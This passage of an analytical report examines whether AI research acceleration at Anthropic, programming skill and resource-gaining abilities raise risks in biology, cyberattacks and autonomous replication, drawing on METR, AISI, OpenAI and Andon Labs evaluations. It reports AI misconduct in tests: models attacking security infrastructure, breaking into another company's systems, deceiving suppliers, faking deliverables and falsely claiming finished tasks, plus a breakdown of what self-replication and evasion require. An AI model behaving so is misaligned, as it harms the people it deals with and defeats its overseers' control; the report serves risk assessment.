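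Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, the chance could still have been 40%, which few people would call very low. Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Employees read in the survey's opening line that it was a main input on whether to rule the capability in or out. METR thought this line and the survey's title could make them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled it out.

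METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it substantially automating a risk-relevant science. The drawback of the second piece of evidence is that a developer can get it only after release.

METR's more lasting objection concerned partial automation. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model was not close to fully automating AI research. METR replied that progress could still become dramatically faster if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the overall direction. It said it was uncertain whether the absence of full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

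By August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one, and plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring by then. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn.) Anthropic's August report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but rud.is noticed less conviction than before.

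METR published two documents in response on 5 November. In one, it reviewed the August report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The other presented an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR studied data on training and computing power and internal benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff.

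The newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in that earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions. METR had warned about this kind of partial automation in May.

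How much of the acceleration is due to AI is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR's best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but METR called this number very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and defended the redactions, partly because the details could help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would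 publish its own analysis.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its line, in a comment that thezvi also quotes. Whether it has depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's pace with that of an earlier period, while the August claim compared it with how fast the work would go without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2, and AI would be multiplying it by about 1.7. If AI was already helping during the earlier period, the true multiple is higher. METR's estimates are consistent with a multiple above or below two, so Anthropic's precautions shouldn't depend on settling which it is.

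### Limits from computing power and laboratory data

Computing power could limit how far the acceleration goes. Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of the research process *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the steps happen one after another, the whole process speeds up by

*Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).*

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. The part that AI doesn't speed up includes the time researchers spend waiting for training runs and experiments, unless AI reduces how many they need.

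| Share of the process that AI speeds up | That share goes 2× faster | That share goes 12× faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 75% | 1.6× | 3.2× | 4× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.7× | 10× |

The middle column matches a figure from Anthropic's staff. Those who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would go only about twice as fast if AI sped up half of the process, so the large self-reports and METR's much smaller estimate don't contradict each other.

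In that case, further progress would have to come from increasing the share that AI speeds up, for example by having models design smaller or fewer experiments. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this because its understanding changed several times during the investigation. Its finding about training compute is also inconclusive, because Anthropic could have relied on computing power that kept growing at its old rate while something else caused the acceleration.

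A lack of domain data could weaken the link to other sciences even if AI research keeps accelerating. A computer can run a program and check the result in seconds, so a company can generate plenty of programming practice for its models. Laboratory data takes longer to produce because cells take days to grow and somebody has to handle them. Faster AI research might therefore produce large gains in programming and mathematics but small ones in laboratory science. Developers can also withhold hazardous biological data from training. Better models don't supply materials, which are *m* in the earlier formula *P = m × k × t*.

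There are reasons to expect at least some carry-over to biology. Much biological knowledge is already published, and a model that reasons better may learn more from the same papers without new experiments. Research groups with their own laboratories could provide data that the papers lack. Faster AI research would also leave less time to test each model for biological risks before a stronger one replaced it, even if skill in biology grew slowly.

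### Does progress in AI research carry over to biology or chemistry?

Anthropic's February report treated AI research as an "early proxy" for automated research in other fields. The proxy works as long as models become able to automate AI research before they can automate dangerous work in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even if AI research doesn't cause gains in those fields. METR thought Anthropic's claim was probably right, but said that Anthropic should argue for it explicitly, ideally with evidence from several sciences. METR didn't investigate the claim in depth because it lacked the relevant expertise.

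Neither METR's May review nor the published findings from its November investigation shows that gains in AI research carry over to biology or chemistry. The November estimates concern the pace of progress on well-specified tasks at one company. The methods METR suggested in May would provide better evidence: comparisons of models with human experts in each field, randomised trials of uplift, and reports from scientists who have tried to automate their own work.

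The acceleration at Anthropic also allows a more direct test. If AI research is a common cause, scores on unsaturated tests in biology and chemistry should also have risen faster after October 2025. If scores rose faster in programming but not in biology, that would be evidence against a strong common cause, unless the developer had deliberately held back biological training. Faster gains in both would support the theory without proving it, since a general improvement in training methods from some other source could have the same effect.

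Until someone has made such comparisons, weak AI research ability is better evidence of low risk in other sciences than strong ability is of high risk. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, gives quick feedback and is the field that AI developers understand best. A model that can't do it well will probably struggle with original work in a laboratory science, but success at AI research doesn't establish that a model can do that work. Anthropic's models now do enough AI research to speed up the company's progress. A developer in that position can no longer infer from weakness in AI research that a model is safe in biology, so it has to test research ability in biology directly.

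## Does skill at programming turn into hacking and autonomy risk?

The work that AI companies train their models to do is much closer to hacking than to laboratory science. Hackers and software engineers both read code, write small programs and get quick feedback from a computer. If programming skill carries over to cyberattacks, a company that improves its coding products also makes its models more dangerous, even if it never trains them on security. Better programming could also increase autonomy risk, because an agent that runs for days without supervision spends much of that time on software work.

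### Programming skills that carry over

Engineers often have to fix code they didn't write, so they read it to find out what it really does, which may differ from what its author intended. People who look for security flaws do the same, because a flaw is often a case the author didn't foresee. Both jobs also involve debugging, which means forming a theory about why a program misbehaves, running the program to check, and revising the theory. Attackers also build small, single-use tools and work through long command-line sessions, in which they have to remember what they have tried and recover when a command fails.

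*SWE-Test* (2026) measures some of these skills by having agents predict inputs for real C and C++ programs. Separate modes test how well agents understand the code, whether they can correct themselves after feedback, and how they explore paths through a program. The best of 15 combinations of model and agent software passed 55.0% of the tasks with feedback, so even the skills most clearly shared with programming were unreliable on this test.

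If programming and hacking skills overlap heavily, an ordinary coding agent should do well at security tasks. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tested this on 104 practice web applications. Each contains a hidden piece of text that an agent can reach only by exploiting a weakness in the application. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5 with no changes for security work, solved 70 in each of two passes and 81 across the two combined. Two other coding agents with the same model solved between 46 and 58 per pass, though they cost less than half as much to run. Adding security instructions didn't improve Codex's score, but using newer GPT models raised it substantially. Purpose-built security systems can still help, but the combined results from repeated runs of plain agents matched or beat some of those systems' published results.

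*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent tries to retrieve hidden text from a vulnerable system. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic, solved 19 of 30, about as many as agents designed for security. Both kinds of agent struggled in the same categories, which suggests that the models limited them more than the surrounding software did.

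Neither study shows that models learned to hack by learning to program. GPT-5 may have learned a lot about security from its training data, and that knowledge would help Codex even though the agent software is general-purpose.

### Secrecy and the choice of target

Programmers rarely need to hide what they are doing. If an engineer has to try a command 50 times before it works, they lose a few minutes. An intruder who does the same inside a monitored network may alert the defenders, so the trial and error that makes someone good at debugging could be a liability in hacking.

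Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, measures evasion of detection and defences separately from other abilities. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (both 2026). GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra are general models, and the two Codex models are specialised for programming.

| Model | Simulated network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
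|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Astra succeeded every time in the first two categories but was no better at evasion than models from months earlier. The comparison is rough, because Irregular may have used different challenges for Astra and ran GPT-5.3-Codex with different agent software from the two GPT-5.2 models. Astra solved 20 of its 22 challenges at least once, so it could often evade detection, but not with the dependability that matters most when an attacker gets only one chance.

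OpenAI's tests also suggest that evasion is a separate skill. In one simulated network, GPT-5.3-Codex initially set off too many alerts, then got past the defences through a mistake in the test environment. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar approaches and failed.

Choosing whom to attack is harder to assess because testers normally supply the target. A real attacker has to know which organisations hold something valuable, how well they defend it and how they would respond. Models may learn some of this from general text, but they won't learn it from fixing software. OpenAI acknowledges that capture-the-flag tests also leave out using false identities, covering for suspicious behaviour and adapting to an opponent. As with planning, a competent criminal can supply these skills, so a model's lack of them is more reassuring about an agent acting alone than about one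 helping a criminal.

### Anthropic's explanation for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, because of the model's cyber skills, gave access only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills. They attribute them to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

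Their method relied on general skills too. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, started Claude Code and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw. The model read the code, formed theories and ran the program to check them. It found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had survived for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. (An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw.)

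The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, complicates the explanation because it was strong at programming but almost never exploited the flaws it could find and fix. Given flaws it had found in Firefox, it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

Gradual general improvement can still cause a sudden jump like this, because reliability compounds over many steps, as in the earlier repair formula. If an exploit took 20 steps, raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 95% would raise the chance of finishing from about 1% to 36%. A developer might therefore see almost no exploits from one model and many from the next without training either on exploits.

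Independent evidence supports the jump better than it supports Anthropic's explanation for it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners also spent far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that weren't real.

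Models therefore seem to have become good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. Transfer from programming skill could explain this order, since finding flaws resembles ordinary code review and few programmers ever write an exploit. Direct training on exploits late in development could also explain it, so we can't tell from the order alone whether the skill transferred from programming.

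### The AI Security Institute's simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could combine individual skills into a whole attack. Taking over its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, starting with initial exploration, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

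According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished this network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts on one network are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better, but it also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

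If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% completion rate would mean a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and a 60% rate would mean 98.4%. Over this many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step doubles the number of completed attacks. More computing also helped. AISI let the models process up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

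The design favours the skills that programmers and attackers share. The agent starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it isn't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone has gained access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Given Irregular's evasion scores, an agent's success on a network without defenders is poor evidence that it would succeed on a defended one.

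### OpenAI's High and Critical classifications

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met this standard, but treated it as High as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

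OpenAI had concluded from past incidents that severe attacks require advanced exploits, end-to-end automation, and consistency. It chose a test for each, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. The model matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag challenges. It scored 90% on the consistency test, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference of about three runs out of 102. It improved most clearly on simulated network scenarios, solving 12 of 15, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. But OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials, so these scores are weak evidence of reliability. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which are long attacks that require planning and recovery.

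GPT-6 Astra reached the level above, Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported significant advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" and said the company couldn't rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold. A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

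OpenAI's experts tested Astra on widely used software, including a browser and an operating system, and gave it no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. It compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also solved 9 of 10 challenges in CyScenarioBench. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", and the Critical definition requires success against "many" such systems. The classification therefore involves some judgement, though the expert tests are much stronger evidence than the precautionary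 case for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Does better programming cause better hacking?

A good way to test whether programming skill carries over to hacking would be to train two copies of a model, give only one of them extra programming practice with no security material in it, and compare their scores on cybersecurity tests. Developers could run this experiment on small models, but the public evidence is less direct.

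Software and cyber scores have risen together. AISI calls software engineering "a skillset related to cyber, but broader" and estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles at a similar rate in both. Overlap in test content probably doesn't explain this. SWE-bench, a widely used software benchmark, draws on twelve code projects, none of them for security, and *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) lists computer security among SWE-bench's least represented topics. But many AI abilities have improved over the same years, so the shared trend can't show that gains in one skill caused gains in the other.

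Comparing coding models with general ones is a sharper test, and it shows no clear advantage for the coding models. With the same agent software, GPT-5.2 Thinking outscored GPT-5.2-Codex in Irregular's network attack category and was slightly ahead in the other two. Of the 11 OpenAI network scenarios that both models attempted, GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight and GPT-5.2 Thinking solved seven, but the scenario that made the difference contained an unintended flaw, which OpenAI later fixed. The general model was already good at programming, so these results show only that further specialisation added little.

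*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) compared five pairs of small open models, each with one coding model and one general model. Without further training, CodeLlama scored 76% at recognising vulnerable code, while the general Llama and Mistral models scored 60% to 64%. But over the full range of tasks, general models did nearly as well as coding models. The models within each pair also differ in age and sometimes in size, so the effect of specialisation is hard to isolate.

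Comparisons between successive models are ambiguous too. GPT-5.3-Codex solved four more network scenarios than GPT-5.2-Codex but scored about the same on OpenAI's test of contributions to a large software project. This is only weak evidence against a close link between programming and hacking, because the software test may have missed a real gain in programming. OpenAI has since said that the test was becoming saturated.

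The main rival explanation is that developers train models on security directly. Security exercises are as convenient for training as programming tasks, because a computer can check the answers to both. Sultana and colleagues found that fine-tuning on security examples beat prompting alone for every task and model they tested, so direct training can help. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to be as helpful as possible on cybersecurity topics with both defensive and offensive uses, while refusing harmful requests. That training may have changed the model's willingness to help more than its skill, but it could have increased both.

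Anthropic's statement is consistent with some of this. A company can avoid explicit training on exploits and still train a model on published security research, bug reports and code repairs. A model that finds unknown flaws can't simply be recalling them, but it may have learned from similar ones. Specialised knowledge clearly helped Astra in at least one case, when it failed to exploit the flaw a benchmark gave it, then recalled another published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on it, so memory of old flaws doesn't explain its whole advantage.

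General improvements and security knowledge probably both contributed to the gain. If general skills account for a large part of it, developers can't keep a strong coding model harmless by removing security material from its training. They should rerun cyber tests whenever a model gets much better at long software tasks, and test separately for evasion.

### AI research and unattended agents

Much of AI research is software work, such as writing training code, running experiments and finding out why a result looks wrong. OpenAI considers debugging a key skill for speeding up research, because a hidden bug can waste computing power and delay the test of an idea. It tested Astra on 41 bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%, better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level that OpenAI associates with High capability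 in AI self-improvement.

Astra is therefore Critical in cybersecurity but below the High mark on research debugging. This shows that a model can reach one threshold and miss another even when both depend on shared skills. It doesn't show that Astra hacks better than it debugs, since OpenAI set the two standards separately. It is also easier to check whether an exploit works than whether an explanation of a strange experimental result is right, because a wrong explanation can look convincing.

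An agent also needs routine software skills to run unattended. It has to install what it needs, notice when a process has stopped, restart it and keep a record of its progress. In its work on the browser, Astra pursued a technical goal for 29 hours without expert guidance. But OpenAI supplied the computers, tools and source code, so the test didn't show that Astra could keep itself running outside the company.

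Programming skill also doesn't determine how an agent will behave when it acts autonomously. After agents in a cyber evaluation broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will attack the surrounding security infrastructure when its assigned task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. This is encouraging evidence about propensity, but models sometimes recognise tests, and OpenAI cautions that a lack of failures in its evaluations doesn't establish that Astra will behave reliably elsewhere.

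## Can AI agents obtain money, computing power and accounts?

OpenAI supplied the computers when Astra spent 29 hours breaking into a browser. An agent outside a company's control would have to get its own computing power, which takes money, an account with a firm that rents servers, and often proof of identity. Resources also matter when a person directs the agent. A group that wants a biological weapon has to buy materials and equipment, hackers need servers to attack from, and either may want to pay for help.

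How much an agent's ability to earn money matters depends on whom it works for. Criminals already have names, addresses and bank accounts. For them, extra income raises *m*, the chance of getting materials in the earlier formula, only if money was the obstacle. It does not help if a supplier refuses to sell to them. An agent with no human partner starts without a name, an address or a bank account, so most tests in this area concern agents that act alone.

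### The parts of the ability

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities an agent needs to survive on its own. The agent has to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to get computing power. It has to install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines and improve its own setup. It also has to recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. The definition doesn't include escaping from the developer, because somebody might steal or leak the weights, and the agent would then already be free.

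Testers can measure some of these parts under realistic conditions and have to imitate others:

| Part | What testers use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Earning or receiving money | Simulated and real shops, past freelance projects, simulated donors | Finding clients, and most illegal income |
| Passing identity checks | A simple imitation of a bank's check | The bank's staff and its later monitoring |
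| Renting servers | Imitation cloud providers, or real accounts opened by the testers | The provider's fraud controls |
| Keeping a service running | A small network of test machines | Anyone trying to find it and shut it down |

METR (formerly ARC Evals) lists legal and ethical restrictions among the obstacles to realistic tests, along with computing costs and the staff time needed to monitor each run. A realistic test of fraud would need a victim, and sending forged documents to a real bank could be a crime. The most realistic evidence is therefore about lawful business, even though a rogue agent might well prefer theft.

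### Early tests with GPT-4 and Claude

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and an early Claude model and gave each 12 tasks. They chose tasks they thought were easier than surviving in the real world, so an agent that could survive there should pass most or all of them. The easiest was searching a computer's files for a password. The harder ones included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open model on a rented server, and making sure the agent's own software would restart after a failure.

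Human overseers intercepted messages to real people. In a phishing task, they played the target, a student who had agreed to take part. They also gave the agents working account details for most tasks, because the agents often failed to open accounts themselves, which would have hidden how well they could do the rest of the task. When a model refused a task, the overseers edited its reply so that it carried on, to measure ability separately from willingness.

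Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. Four of the nine successes were on the password search. No agent completed the wallet task, although one created a wallet and then got stuck in a loop looking for its credentials. One agent rented a large server and copied the relevant code onto it but didn't get the model working. In the restart task, an agent issued a command that would have shut it down if its real software had been on that machine. Many failures came from poor troubleshooting, such as concluding that a password was invalid when the fault was in the agent's own code.

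Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate and adapt, but that the tests couldn't rule out this ability in the next generation of models. Better agent software might make agents more capable, and so might further training, even if it has a different purpose. For example, the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned to be more helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version.

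Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a set of self-proliferation tasks in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute considers that early replication tests covered only some aspects of the problem, such as whether an agent could copy weights between machines or launch a basic successor.

### RepliBench and the rise in replication scores

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* covers more of the problem. It adapts fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a failure back through the events that could cause it. It starts from an AI system that spreads across the internet and works back to four requirements. The agent must obtain its weights, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them while avoiding human control. *RepliBench* splits each requirement further until the parts can be tested, which gives 20 evaluations.

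The agents worked in a sealed environment, with imitation payment processors and cloud providers where possible. Their tasks included opening a cloud account, sending cryptocurrency, passing a simple "know your customer" identity check and building a control system for a network of machines.

AISI ran seven leading models. In 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, falling to nine on the hardest versions. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A real provider might block an applicant after the first failure or two, although an agent with many copies could tolerate losing some applications.

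Models did best on tasks with a clear interface, such as choosing a suitable machine on a cloud provider's website. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely. AISI thought this would keep them out of the traditional financial system "without human enablers", but expected models to do better on the check as image generators improved. Some scores may understate ability, because models occasionally reported finishing a task without doing anything, or identified the simulation and refused to continue.

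AISI says that a model that can't do every component task probably can't replicate, but that success on all of them wouldn't prove that it can. The first inference depends on the fault tree including only tasks that an agent can't avoid. An agent wouldn't need to pass an identity check if a person lent it a bank account, or if a provider accepted cryptocurrency without checking who the customer was.

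The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. AISI still thought models were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing.

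An agent's average success rate across the four requirements can be much higher than the rate at which it completes all four. If the requirements are independent, an agent that succeeds at each one 60% of the time completes all four in 13% of attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at two and 30% at the other two has the same average but completes all four in only 7% of attempts. AISI's results look more like the second case, because models were good at obtaining money and computing power but worse at installing themselves and staying in place.

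That judgement is now old, because AISI's report covered models released up to October 2025. Models have since become much better at long software tasks, and installing and maintaining a service mostly involves such tasks. AISI would have to repeat the tests on current models before anyone could assume that these models are still weak at the later stages.

An agent may also not need to open an account, because some tools let it use one whose owner has already passed the checks. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data.

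### Running a shop

The company Andon Labs tests whether an agent can make a profit over a long period. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test, in which the agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers (some of them dishonest), pays daily fees and handles refunds and failed deliveries. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would reach about $63,000.

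Scores have risen quickly but remain well below the human estimate. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in August. That is about 18% of the human estimate, though the comparison is rough because Opus 5 was competing with other models for customers.

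Agents have done worse at running real shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents chose the stock and set the prices, and people refilled the machines for a fee. Sales exceeded $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 during a promotion.

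Anthropic ran its own shop experiment with Andon Labs, and the outcome was similar. In one version, an agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices while a second agent acted as its chief executive. The agents started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism describes the result as financial ruin.

These shops were harder to run than ordinary ones in one respect, because customers who work with AI enjoy tricking it. Andon Labs saw several attempts at each site on most days. The seven machines also used models that are now more than a year old, and Andon Labs thought their training as obliging chatbots made them bad at refusing discounts. A newer model, or one trained to bargain hard, could do much better. Still, the real shops show that an agent can handle each small task well and lose everything through one absurd decision. A simulation with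 predictable customers may not provoke such a decision.

### Profit in a shop and resources for harm

Profit in a simulated shop is some evidence about whether an agent could obtain resources to cause harm, because the agent has to keep track of its money and commitments over millions of tokens. It would need the same ability to run a criminal business. But the simulation gives the agent a lawful business with an account and a steady flow of customers. The agent never has to prove its identity, hide the source of its money or replace a server that a provider has shut down. In RepliBench, models failed the identity check and struggled to set up agents that would keep running.

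The scores also depend on both skill and willingness to cheat. Opus 5 invented rival bids to put pressure on suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less than its predecessors. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had partly returned to the deceptive conduct of earlier models.

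Opus 4.8's lower profit therefore doesn't establish that it was less able to raise money. It may have been just as able but less willing, and a criminal who stole the weights could try to train that reluctance away. To measure the capability, testers would have to instruct every model to use the same methods, including dishonest ones, and compare the results.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) measured only willingness in *PropensityBench*. They gave models two tools that would finish the same task, one safe and one harmful, and made the safe one return errors. They then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The tests covered self-proliferation, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Across all four areas, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79% of cases under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 16% of cases when the tool's name sounded harmful and 59% when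 it sounded harmless, although the warnings about the consequences were identical.

The tools were simulated, so using them took no skill. Constant errors left the model no safe way to finish, though it could still refuse or give up. The experiment suggests that an agent short of money or computing power might take a harmful shortcut without any prior wish to spread, but it can't show how often a real agent would face that choice.

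### Freelance work

A more direct test of earning power is whether clients would pay for an agent's work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animation, data analysis and web applications. Human judges compare the agent's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's is at least as good.

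The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 scored 15.8% less than eight months later. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Whether this would support an agent depends on what it spends. The projects are worth $600 on average. If clients pay in full for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, and acceptance doesn't depend on the price, the expected fee per project is $600 times the automation rate. The Center capped each model's spending per project.

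| Model | Automation rate | Expected fee per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

If every attempt cost the full spending limit, no model would make money, and Fable 5 would lose the most per attempt despite its higher rate. But most attempts cost less than the limit, so some of these models may have been profitable. Agents were no less successful at jobs that had taken a professional longer, so an agent could also choose long jobs, which presumably pay more.

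To choose well, the agent has to know which of its work is good enough, and models are poor at this. An automated judge that the Center built from a leading model accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 covered up a malformed 3D model with a convincing picture from an image generator. A judge that didn't open the 3D file would miss this, and a client might too, at least until after paying. A dishonest agent could therefore earn more than its automation rate suggests for as long as its reputation lasted.

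The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can win a job, open an account on a freelance site or deal with a client who changes the brief. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness, but they think its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

Models newer than Fable 5 may earn more. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9%, and several other models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, score above 40%. Passing a task requires a result that testers can verify, which is different from satisfying a client, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

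### What a population of rogue agents would have to earn

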